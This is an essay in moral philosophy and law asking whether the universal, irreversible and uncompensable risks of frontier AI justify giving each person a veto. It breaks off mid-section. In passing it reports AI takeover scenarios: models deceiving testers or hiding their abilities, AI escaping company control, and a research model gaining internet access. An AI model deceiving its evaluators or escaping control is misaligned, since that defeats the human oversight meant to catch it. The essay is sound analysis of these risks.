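# Whether universal, irreversible risks from advanced AI justify something like an individual veto

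## Why people are usually denied a veto over risk, and what might change that

The ethics of risk is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with when one person may expose another to a chance of harm. Such exposure is called risk imposition, whether or not the harm occurs. A central question is whether the person at risk has an individual veto, a moral or legal power to make an activity impermissible by refusing consent to its risk. Most ethicists say no, because nearly every activity puts somebody at some risk.

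Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the question, because some researchers fear that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares the companies building such systems to a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing everybody in the car. The driver, unlike the companies, asks his passengers first. Such an AI catastrophe would be irreversible, and the risk is universal, falling on every living person, so nobody can opt out by moving away or abstaining. The dispute is over whether these features justify something like the veto that people lack over ordinary risks.

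### One driver, one town

The principle that nobody may endanger you without your consent has obvious appeal. In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, the philosopher Smith describes a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty and the stranger sleeps through it, so he is neither hurt nor frightened. The gunman has still wronged him, and a bystander could rightly have used force to stop the gunman. A natural explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed.

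Suppose a woman wants to drive to work, which slightly raises everyone's chance of dying in a crash. If she needs the consent of all 10,000 neighbors in her town, any one of them can stop her. If each neighbor independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of refusing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if one resident may forbid another to drive, the driver may forbid him to heat his house with coal, because the smoke endangers her health. Everyone could then block everyone else, resulting in "a society of stalemates". Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, because a right never to face risk without consent would forbid almost all ordinary activity. In Smith's most trivial example, making toast might start a fire that kills a neighbor, with a probability on the order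 of one in billions, but surely the neighbor has no right to forbid the toaster's use.

The paralysis problem also arises in arguments about AI. Decker writes in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a believer in duty-based ethics could hardly oppose artificial general intelligence without hypocrisy, since developing it only raises the possibility that people may die. The charge holds if the objector has no principled way to distinguish developing it from making ordinary products that also carry some risk of death, such as toasters.

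### Actual and hypothetical consent

Hansson distinguishes actual consent from hypothetical consent. Actual consent is agreement that people really give, and requiring it gives everyone a veto. Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person would have reason to give. Requiring only this would let people in the town drive again, because everyone there plausibly has reason to accept rules under which all may drive.

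The drawback of hypothetical consent is that nobody can refuse. A resident who shouts "no" at the town meeting has still consented hypothetically if she had good reason to say yes. Whether a risk receives hypothetical consent also depends on how the imagined chooser deals with uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, the philosopher John Rawls expected people who did not know their own place in a future society to make its worst position as good as possible, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximize the probability-weighted average. A chooser who guards against the worst would turn down a gamble on extinction that an averaging chooser might accept for a large enough gain. Hansson concludes that if everybody agrees only because they all apply the same decision rule, the contract adds little to that rule.

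*Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong's paper on deliberate interventions in the climate, discusses another model, implied consent, which we infer from what people do or fail to do. Someone who keeps driving arguably accepts the dangers of traffic, but staying on Earth doesn't show in the same way that a person accepts a risk to the whole planet.

Medicine does give individuals a veto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the requirement of informed consent lets a single non-expert, the patient or research participant, block what the experts propose. Häggström discusses Hansson's 2006 argument against extending this veto to engineering projects. If every affected person had a veto, projects that affect many people would become impossible. Any weaker arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and so should not be called informed consent.

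The medical model of consent also suits construction projects poorly for other reasons. A surgeon knows who the patient is, but the builders of a dam cannot list exactly whom it will affect. A patient also accepts or rejects a finished proposal, while people who live downstream of a dam may care more about which alternatives the planners consider. The medical model fits a company's dealings with its customers and employees better, because the company can approach them one at a time.

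A universal risk removes part of the listing problem, since the people affected include everyone alive. It doesn't solve the problem for future generations because, as Wong notes, explicit consent would require the agreement of people who do not exist yet. A universal risk also makes another problem worse, because one person who refuses a worldwide project decides for billions of others, whereas a patient who refuses surgery mainly decides what happens to her own body. Häggström wants democratic consent rather than individual vetoes, through elections in which AI risk is a leading issue and voters understand it. That would give power to majorities, so a lone objector could still lose.

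### A threshold, or a duty to pay

Philosophers have tried two main ways of keeping a right against risk without prohibiting ordinary activities such as driving. One is to say that people have a right only against risks above some probability. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a limit of concern for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He adds that these are levels people do accept, not necessarily levels they ought to accept. The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could supply any such number. Such a theory counts even the theft of a pin as a violation, so it sets no minimum size of harm and has no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability.

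Smith uses two cases to show the problem with choosing a numerical threshold anyway. In the first, the threshold is 1 in 500,000, and the gunman chooses at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The stranger's risk is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but it would still be wrong for the gunman to pull the trigger. In the second case, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump toxic waste in a pond, exposing one neighbor to a 1-in-1,000 risk, or in a river, exposing a million people to a risk of 1 in a million each. If the threshold lies between those figures, only dumping in the pond infringes anyone's right. But if the million risks are independent, the chance that dumping in the river harms somebody is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent.

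Extinction risk from AI differs from the river because everyone would die together, so a 1-in-a-million chance of death for each person is also a 1-in-a-million chance of 8 billion deaths. Häggström calculates the average toll as 8,000 deaths, though he hesitates to base a prohibition on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. A threshold based only on each person's own risk takes no account of the scale of the loss.

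At higher probabilities, though, an opponent of AI development may need only a threshold. Häggström puts the current risk of human extinction from AI well into double-digit percentages. If he is right, the risk is at least 1,000 times higher than even a limit of 1 in 10,000, and AI projects would violate a right against high risks while cars and toasters would not. The special features of AI risk therefore matter most to people who think the probability is low or unknown.

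The other solution keeps a right against every risk, however small, but lets people infringe it if they pay compensation. If drivers owe compensation only to the people they injure, the rule fails for fatal accidents, because nobody can compensate the dead. McCarthy instead makes people liable for the risk they impose, whether or not it causes harm. Handfield and Pisciotta (2005), in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, explain the appeal of this view with two people who carelessly shoot in the direction of a third. One misses by luck, which seems a poor reason to excuse him. But the driver in the town would then owe a tiny sum to every pedestrian she passes, and finding them all and calculating each debt would be nearly as paralyzing as asking their permission. Excusing the trivial debts would bring back the need for a threshold.

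### Four reasons and four features

Those who argue for treating AI differently leave these general problems unsolved. For each of the usual reasons for denying people a veto, they look for a feature of AI risk that defeats it.

A general veto would stop ordinary life, but a veto over a rare kind of project that only a few organizations carry out, such as training frontier AI systems, would not. Defining that kind of project is difficult. "Anything that might end civilization" is too broad because, as Häggström observes, even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a global catastrophe. He mentions the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War. The definition therefore needs a minimum probability, which means setting a threshold again. This threshold is easier to set because it only has to separate a few projects from activities like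 crossing a street. A wide range of figures would do that, unless the risk from the projects is itself minute.

Ordinary risks are also mutual. Drivers endanger one another, and each gains the freedom to drive. Hansson bases his account of acceptable risk on such exchanges, but he allows the person at risk to benefit in other ways, provided that the whole system is fair and works to that person's advantage. The risk from AI is non-reciprocal because most people impose no comparable risk on those who build it. The builders would die in a catastrophe too, but they chose to run the risk. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) considers it especially troubling when a person has no say over a risk and somebody else gets the chance of a benefit. Whether AI also benefits the people it endangers, and by enough, is a separate question of fact.

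The possibility of compensation also matters. A court can make a careless driver pay for a broken leg, but the gravest AI risks are non-compensable, because no later payment could make good the loss. Towns allow cars even though a dead pedestrian cannot receive money, but a fatal crash still leaves a family who can claim and an insurer who can pay. Extinction would leave nobody to claim or pay. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what people could realistically repair.

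Finally, objectors can often avoid the risk. According to the Cato Institute's *Imposed Risk Controversies*, nobody, strictly speaking, imposes a risk on a buyer who knowingly moves close to a dangerous plant, although the plant may have imposed one on the previous owner. People already have less choice about large installations. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the danger from liquefied natural gas facilities, which people tend to bear involuntarily, with the danger from a fatty diet, which they more or less choose. Nobody can move away from a universal risk. But if everyone exposed to a risk had a veto, a universal risk would give one to every person on Earth, which is awkward for anyone defending a veto. If one person in a billion refused, about eight people would, and any one of them could end the project. Requiring actual consent to universal risks would therefore prohibit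 them in practice, and whoever proposes the rule has to defend it as a prohibition.

### The argument in numbered steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Each person has a claim that others not expose her to a risk of grave harm without her consent, unless something defeats that claim.
2. For ordinary risks, four considerations defeat it: a veto would stop ordinary life, the risks are mutual and repay those who bear them, payment can make losses good, and objectors can often avoid exposure.
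3. A few actors create the gravest AI risks, through a rare kind of project, so a veto over such projects would leave ordinary life standing.
4. These risks are non-reciprocal.
5. They are non-compensable.
6. They are universal.
7. Nothing else defeats the claim, and in particular the cost of refusing does not.
8. Therefore each person holds a veto over the projects that create these risks.

Not everyone will accept step 1. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* contrasts two principles. Under the collectivist principle, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if a greater benefit outweighs it, no matter who receives the benefit. Under the individualist principle, the benefit has to go to the person at risk. Hansson tests the collectivist principle with a gas leak in a factory. Sending in a repairman gives him a 90 percent chance of dying. Venting the gas gives each of 10,000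 neighbors a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, for an average of 10 deaths. Sending the repairman leads to fewer expected deaths, yet Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to do it. Someone who sees no reason to hesitate in that case has little reason to accept step 1. The special features of AI will not provide one, because steps 3 to 6 only remove objections to a claim that already exists.

Step 2 can be read in two ways. If each of the four considerations is enough by itself to defeat a veto, the argument supports a veto only over projects that have all four features. If the considerations defeat a veto only in combination, the absence of one may be enough to restore it. Cases that have only some of the features can help decide between these readings.

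Most of the controversy is about step 7. Stopping or delaying AI may deprive people of benefits, such as new cures. According to the symmetry reply, people who block AI therefore also expose others to death and loss, so AI's supporters would hold vetoes too. Unless blocking a benefit differs morally from imposing a risk, the two sets of vetoes would repeat the town's stalemate on a larger scale. The outcome would then depend on the default, the option that takes effect when no proposal gets the consent it needs.

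### How strong a veto

An absolute power to refuse would let one person stop a project, whatever its benefits and however many others want it. Few theories of rights include such a power. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, holds that most rights are not absolute, and that one may use another person's property to save a life if the owner can survive without it. He keeps some strict limits, including a ban on sacrificing one person for the sake of others. He also holds that people have a right, within limits, to put others at risk, because prohibiting this entirely would restrict their freedom too much.

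Instead of an absolute veto, Steigleder proposes a more limited right, under which other people need good enough reasons before they put anyone at risk of a harm that matters. This right can be outweighed. McCarthy defends a similar right with the case of a sick man who takes a drug from someone else's stockpile because he will die if he waits to ask. The man infringes the owner's right but acts permissibly. Smith sees a danger in applying this to every small risk, because a right is worth very little if a wish for toast can outweigh it.

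The claim has more force against grave risks, where the quality of the reasons clearly matters. Knutsson compares a driver who speeds past pedestrians to get an injured stranger to a hospital with one who speeds only to heighten someone's pleasure, and finds the second unjustifiable. By the same standard, convenience would be a poor reason for risking everyone's life with AI, and a cure for a common fatal disease would be a much better one. Good intentions count for less than one might expect. Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who plays the 100,000-revolver game on a stranger because a third party has promised him toast. He does not want to endanger anyone, but he is hardly better than someone who does.

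A shifted burden of proof is the weakest of the three candidates. No single refusal stops a project, but the project has to wait until its backers have made their case. For Hansson, they have to justify exposing Ms. Smith in particular to the risk, whereas in conventional risk analysis they would only have to show that the risk is acceptable in the abstract. Häggström wants AI developers to show convincingly, before they deploy a system, that the risk is small. The precautionary principle in international treaties and European law is related but more modest, and allows authorities to act against a danger that scientists have reason to suspect but have not established. A burden of proof also requires somebody with the authority to decide whether the developers have met it, such as a regulator or a court, whereas under an individual veto each person decides for herself and does not have to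 give a reason.

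## Frontier AI development: who imposes the risk, who bears it and who is asked

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with every human being "without our permission". Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers kills about 17 percent of the time. Russell cites higher estimates of the risk of human extinction by two people whose companies build AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts it at up to 25 percent, and Elon Musk puts it at 30 percent.

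Smith's gunman wrongs the sleeping stranger even though the chamber turns out to be empty. If Russell's comparison is fair, humanity's survival so far doesn't show that the companies were entitled to risk it.

Russell also blames governments. At a summit in New Delhi, he called it "a total dereliction of duty" to let private entities gamble with everyone's life (Fortune, 2026). But he does not demand a veto. When the podcast's host asked whether he would press a button to stop all AI progress, he answered "Not yet", because he still sees a decent chance of building AI with guaranteed safety. He compares the public to the neighbors of a planned nuclear power station who ask the chief engineer how he will prevent an explosion and learn that he has no real answer. Those neighbors want an answer, so the comparison supports a burden of proof better than it supports a right to refuse for any reason.

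Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, made a related complaint when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He took the job even though he put the chance that such technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought no private company, including Anthropic, should have the power to endanger everyone alive. Ideally no single government would have it either, though he was less sure that this was feasible. Carlsmith objects to the power itself, so a law that removed it would meet his objection without giving anyone a veto.

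### The taxi driver and the chief executive

Häggström wrote his paper in August 2025, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Like the taxi driver at the drawbridge, Altman was weighing a useful result against a chance of killing everyone involved. Häggström names three differences between Altman and the driver, and thinks each gives Altman more reason for restraint.

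The passengers in the taxi know that the risk is 1 percent, but nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. That uncertainty alone doesn't justify caution, since the risk could be tiny. It does so only if developers have to show that the risk is small, as Häggström believes they do. He doubts that their safety tests can show this. No finite number of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use, and a model capable of deceiving its testers can hide its abilities. Testing also requires running the model, which gives a skilled manipulator a chance to influence the testers before they have assessed it. If he is right, requiring developers to show that the risk is small would amount to a ban until somebody invents better methods. OpenAI did not hold itself to that standard when it released GPT-4 in 2023. Its technical report concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable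 of" replicating and gathering resources on its own, and added that these risks needed further research.

The stakes are also much larger, with 8 billion lives at risk instead of four, and all the good GPT-5 might do instead of five minutes saved. But size matters less than Häggström suggests, because each passenger in a taxi holding 8 billion would still face a 1 percent chance of death to save five minutes. The case for restraint becomes stronger only if extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths, or if AI offers each person a worse trade-off than the driver does. A regular user surely gets more than five minutes' worth of good from GPT-5, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for speed relies on far larger benefits.

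Permission is the difference that matters most for a veto, and it doesn't depend on any such weighing. The driver asks everyone in the car, whereas Altman, according to Häggström, has asked very few people, or perhaps none. A driver who accelerated without asking would seem to wrong his passengers even if most of them would have said yes.

### The Faust parameter

Häggström borrows a measure of acceptable risk from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In 2023 Aaronson proposed that each person name their "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction at which they would still let AI development go on. He put his own at 2 percent, reasoning that many other things threaten humanity's survival and that AI might save us from them. With 8 billion people alive, a 2 percent risk of extinction means 160 million deaths on average. Häggström does not give his own parameter and says only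 that it is far below the current risk.

He warns against applying the number to each new model separately. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it should be equally acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude or Gemini. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power of *n*. Extinction becomes more likely than survival at the 35th release, when the chance of having survived them all falls from 50.3 to 49.3 percent.

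Independence means that every release carries a 2 percent risk, however many earlier releases have gone well. This assumption could overstate or understate the total risk. It would overstate it if the only danger were a flaw shared by all models that had a 2 percent chance of existing and would be fatal at the first release, because 35 releases would then be no more dangerous than one. It would understate it if the risk grew as models became more capable. For example, if the risk were 1 percent for the first release and rose by one percentage point with each later release, the chance of survival would fall below one half after only 12 releases. A growing risk seems the more natural assumption because each generation of models can do things that the previous one could not, so a good safety record offers only limited reassurance.

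Releases may also be the wrong thing to count, because AI could escape a company's control without one. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) relays a scenario from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which a swarm of AI agents inside a company gains control of the company and then spreads across the internet.

According to Häggström, Aaronson meant the 2 percent to cover continued AI development as a whole. To keep the total that low over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent. Nobody divides that 2 percent among the developers. If five companies each accepted a total risk of 2 percent, the combined risk would be nearly 10 percent.

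People will also set different limits on acceptable risk, and someone's limit has to prevail. Under an individual veto, the most cautious person in the world would decide. At present, the developer willing to accept the most risk comes closer to deciding, because one company's caution does not bind its competitors.

Häggström would leave the decision to voters. He rejects giving each person a veto because it would halt the technological progress that has created so much wealth. That objection is much weaker against a veto limited to projects with, say, a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, since few of the projects that made the world rich carried such a risk. Even if the companies' plans succeed, he expects them to wreak havoc in the labor market and transform every part of society, and he thinks voters are entitled to be asked about that as well as about extinction. He cites polls suggesting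 that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence.

### How large insiders think the risk is

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds that Hubinger considers current risks low and that the figure describes a future without proper safeguards. A 10 percent risk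 spread evenly over ten years is about 1 percent a year, similar to the risk of jumping the drawbridge once a year.

Other insiders give similar or higher estimates. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gives a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover in the next year, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He puts the chance close to 50 percent over three years if the companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

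Christiano's figures are not directly comparable with Hubinger's, because a takeover need not kill everyone. In a Toronto lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge on Earth as humans are today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. For survivors, the loss of control could still be irreversible.

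Some writers dismiss the extinction risk. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public. Companies may profit from making their products sound immensely powerful, but that motive does not easily explain why a researcher would give up his job over the danger. Ball's suspicion is easier to sustain because the insiders' probability estimates are personal judgments about something that has never happened, so nobody can derive them from past cases.

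But an objector doesn't need the insiders to be right. Someone who is 99 percent sure that the risk is zero, and gives the remaining 1 percent to Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent, faces an overall extinction risk of 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the highest limit that Hansson usually found for lethal risks. This reasoning only works if the estimate deserves the 1 percent, so it doesn't let anybody stop anything just by announcing a frightening number. A forecast from people who build and study these systems has a better claim to that weight than a stranger's.

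The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* gives a separate reason why the developers' beliefs matter. A gunman who fires at a stranger, thinking his revolver is loaded, acts terribly even if somebody has secretly removed the bullets. So a skeptic can consistently dismiss the danger and still condemn a company whose leaders believe in it. But that condemnation doesn't give anyone a veto, because if the skeptics are right, there is no grave risk to refuse.

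### How few decide

The argument for a veto assumes that a few actors create the risk. In 2026 only a few train the most advanced models, but the number able to impose the risk has been growing. Häggström recounts that DeepMind set out to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI was founded partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and Musk's xAI.

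Governments could add to the number of actors imposing the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that an official US commission recommended in 2024 a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches people on most cognitive tasks. Theft could add others. Christiano warns that China could steal an American company's superintelligence, and he wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

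Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the assumption weaker still. Russell thinks that within a year such models could create a danger comparable to handing weapons to billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). Users can remove the safeguards and might then use a model to make biological weapons, and nobody can recall a model once it has spread. A veto over misuse would be unworkable because it would have to cover billions of potential users. A veto over publishing the model would apply only to the developer, but it would have to come before publication. As another control, Russell suggests that chip manufacturers build in a security lock that users cannot remove.

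### Users, bystanders and those who would pay

More than a billion people use AI, but this is weak evidence that they consent to the risks of developing it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe agrees to use a service, and has probably never considered whether a later model might kill her. She would face the same danger if she had never opened an account. About seven-eighths of humanity may not use AI at all, and other people's use of it could hardly count as their consent.

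Wide use is better evidence of a shared benefit. Hansson accepts a risk if it belongs to a fair system that works to the advantage of the person exposed, and an AI tutor or a faster diagnosis is a real advantage. But people already have the models that provide these things and could go on using them if companies stopped training more powerful ones, so only the benefits a new model would add count in its favor. These may still be large, especially in medicine, and may reach people who never use AI. Non-users are also harmed if AI takes over their work. Whether the exchange is fair to them depends on how the gains are distributed, which can't be inferred from the number of users.

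Extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Compensation would also be impossible after an AI takeover that left people alive, because the company responsible would no longer control anything it could pay with, and no court could make the AI pay. Russell describes a conversation with the head of a leading AI company who regarded an accident on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, because it would finally push governments to regulate. He notes that recent estimates put the cost of Chernobyl at more than $1 trillion. Paying for a smaller disaster like this would be extremely hard, but there would be survivors to pay, so the argument that irreparable loss justifies a veto doesn't extend to it.

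People also can't avoid the most serious risks by moving. The podcast's host asked Russell whether he should find a bunker, and Russell said it wouldn't help because a superintelligent system could find him there.

### Who can stop a model now

OpenAI paused some of its own AI work twice in 2026, which is evidence against what would otherwise be a strong practical objection to any veto, that nobody could stop these systems. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, reported a two-week pause in August of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order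 to halt.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

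A small number of executives and officials therefore have the power to stop frontier AI development. They can also let it resume without asking the people at risk. American officials answer to voters, but only about 4 percent of the world's population lives in the United States. For everyone else, a foreign company or government makes the decision.

It is less clear that an executive could stop for good. Russell told NDTV that the heads of AI companies say in private that they wish they could stop, and that only Amodei has said so publicly. On the podcast, Russell said they feel trapped because investors would replace anyone who gave up the race. OpenAI's pauses don't refute this, since they lasted only days or weeks. Franzen reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier. With such cooperation, no single company would have to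 stop alone.

### "Someone else will build it"

Developers often answer that their rivals would carry on without them. Häggström quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". He accepts that such thinking partly explains why companies take the risk, but denies that it excuses them. A gunman has no right to fire at the sleeping stranger even if a second gunman is waiting to do so.

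The defense is stronger when a company claims to be safer than its rivals. Suppose a rival's project carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and a more careful company's project carries 5 percent. If the careful company replaces the rival, everyone's risk halves. Each person would have reason to prefer that, so the company could claim hypothetical consent. But if the company joins the race and the rival carries on, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 percent, assuming the two risks are independent. Joining then helps only if it also reduces the rival's own risk to about 5 percent, perhaps through safety research that the rival adopts. The industry's history counts against this defense, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all still build frontier models, and the later companies have not displaced the earlier ones.

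Carlsmith's defense of working at Anthropic relies on this kind of indirect effect. A safety-minded company at the frontier can study dangerous behavior in the best models, share what it finds and support regulation. He judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but was less sure than he would like to be. He also conceded that AI's medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. He thinks building it could be justified only by the possibility that somebody else will build it anyway.

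Even if this kind of defense succeeds, it answers only someone who wants one company to stop. It doesn't answer someone who objects to all of the companies, because each company's defense depends on the others continuing, and they would not continue if governments stopped them all. Russell's charge against governments is therefore harder to answer than his charge against the companies.

Governments can use the same defense about each other, with China as the usual example. Rendall and colleagues doubt its premise, because China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They warn that if the United States races anyway, it could provoke the competition it fears, and would risk being overtaken, starting a war or losing control of AI. Häggström adds that China's leaders are unlikely to be more eager than America's to destroy the world.

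These replies weaken the defense without eliminating it. Carlsmith observes that some developers say they would press ahead whatever anyone else did, so a careful company cannot count on others to hold back if it does. In the example with two companies, an objector who could veto only the careful one might do better to let it proceed if it was about to displace its rival. To protect people reliably, a veto would have to bind every developer in every country, and only governments acting together could enforce that. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition in October 2025, want something close to this.

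## A burst reservoir and a capped nuclear liability: risks neither returned nor repaid

A ban would give people more than the law usually offers someone endangered by a neighbor. Courts let many dangerous activities continue and make whoever runs them pay for the damage. The best-known English example is a lawsuit over a flooded coal mine.

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for their mill. Disused mine workings lay beneath the site, including five vertical shafts full of soil and rubbish. The engineer and contractor noticed the shafts but took too little care over them, and the mill owners knew nothing of the danger. As the reservoir filled, the weight of the water broke through the shafts. The water ran through the old workings into a mine that Thomas Fletcher was operating next door.

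In *Rylands v Fletcher*, Fletcher lost in the first court, won on appeal, and won again in 1868 in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Lord Cairns reasoned that if water had gathered naturally on the mill owners' land and seeped into the mine, Fletcher could not have complained. But the owners had brought the water there for their own purposes, and he said they did so "at their own peril". Lord Cranworth added that someone who does this must pay for the damage however careful he has been, a rule lawyers call strict liability.

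The comparison with AI is fairly close, since an AI company also creates something for its own purposes and has to keep it from escaping. Under the same rule, the company would have to pay for any damage its system did after escaping, even if nobody could prove carelessness. But the Lords did not require mill owners to ask their neighbors before building a reservoir, so the mine owner had a right to money after the flood but no right to prevent the reservoir from being built.

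### Risks that nobody returns

People keep many things that do damage if they escape, such as oil in a furnace tank, and no one thinks they should be strictly liable. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) therefore offers what he considers a better explanation of the ruling, which compares the risks that the two parties impose on each other. Two motorists endanger each other about equally, so if they collide while driving normally, neither owes the other anything. The mill owners endangered the mine owner, who posed no comparable risk to them. If they had built the reservoir in textile country, among many other mills and dams, the neighbors would all have exposed one another to flooding, and Fletcher thinks strict liability would have made little sense.

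He bases this on a principle of equal security, under which everyone has a right to as much safety as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else. Anyone harmed by a risk beyond the shared background level can claim damages. By this standard, frontier AI is more like the reservoir than like traffic, because a farmer who has never used a chatbot imposes no risk on OpenAI's staff comparable to the risk of death their work may impose on him.

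Fletcher's discussion of aircraft shows why the risk from advanced AI isn't reciprocal even if developers and their families would die too. American law, as he describes it, makes pilots and aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, though not for collisions in the air. Reciprocity depends on the risks each party imposes on the other. A pilot whose plane falls on a house will probably die in the crash, but the homeowner imposed no risk on him.

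The developers' own exposure gives them a reason to be careful, but the strength of that reason depends on what they stand to gain. An executive who expects great wealth or a place in history from success may accept a risk that would clearly not be worth taking for the farmer, even though a disaster would kill them both.

The companies impose reciprocal risks on one another, like planes sharing a flight path. Under Fletcher's theory, a company complaining about a rival would have to show that the rival was unusually reckless by the standards of the group. Everyone else, like the homeowner, would not have to show this, because they bear the companies' risks without imposing comparable ones in return.

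Fletcher also recognizes two excuses, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. He cites a court that excused a cab driver who endangered a crowd of pedestrians by leaping from his moving cab to escape a gunman. An AI company might say that competition compels it in the same way, but losing business is a much weaker threat than a gun. A company whose leaders publish estimates of the danger cannot plead ignorance of it either. Fletcher distinguishes excusing an act from justifying it. An excuse leaves the rule against the act in place, so even a company with a good excuse for its last model would have no right to build the next.

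Other legal scholars doubt that reciprocity should matter this much. Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, objects that nobody can say which risks are of the same kind. Suppose one neighbor keeps an ocelot, a wildcat that pounces from high places, and another hangs heavy safes over the sidewalk. Both create "risks from above", but it would be strange to say that the two risks cancel out. Similarly, a defender of AI could describe its danger as a contribution to global catastrophe, and point out that the farmer contributes a little to climate change. The objection is strongest when the two risks are similar in size. If a company exposes each person to a 1 percent chance of death, almost nobody imposes a risk that large in return, however one classifies the risks.

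Hurd also denies that imposing a risk wrongs anyone if no harm follows. In her view, someone who walks under a hanging safe that never falls, and never learns of it, is no worse off. She would leave reckless conduct to the criminal law, which punishes it whether or not anybody gets hurt. Smith's case of the sleeping stranger is a good reason to disagree, because the gunman seems to wrong the stranger even when the chamber is empty. But if Hurd is right, civil courts could never respond to a risk of extinction, because nobody would be wronged until the extinction happened, and by then no courts would be left. Any remedy would have to come from the state, acting for the public, and no individual would control it.

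Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects the reciprocity principle for a different reason. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far either party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. The first favors people who object to AI, since they cannot avoid the risk. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that harm usually takes two parties, and the mine would not have flooded if nobody had dug it. But Steigleder observes that the people at risk are often fully entitled to be where they are, and people are surely entitled to live on Earth. The second consideration might favor the developers, if the people AI endangers also benefit enough from it.

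### A fair share of the benefits

Hansson gives the most careful account of how benefits could justify imposing a risk on someone who imposes none in return. He proposes a rule for when the right not to be put at risk can be overridden, then revises it to fix a case it gets wrong.

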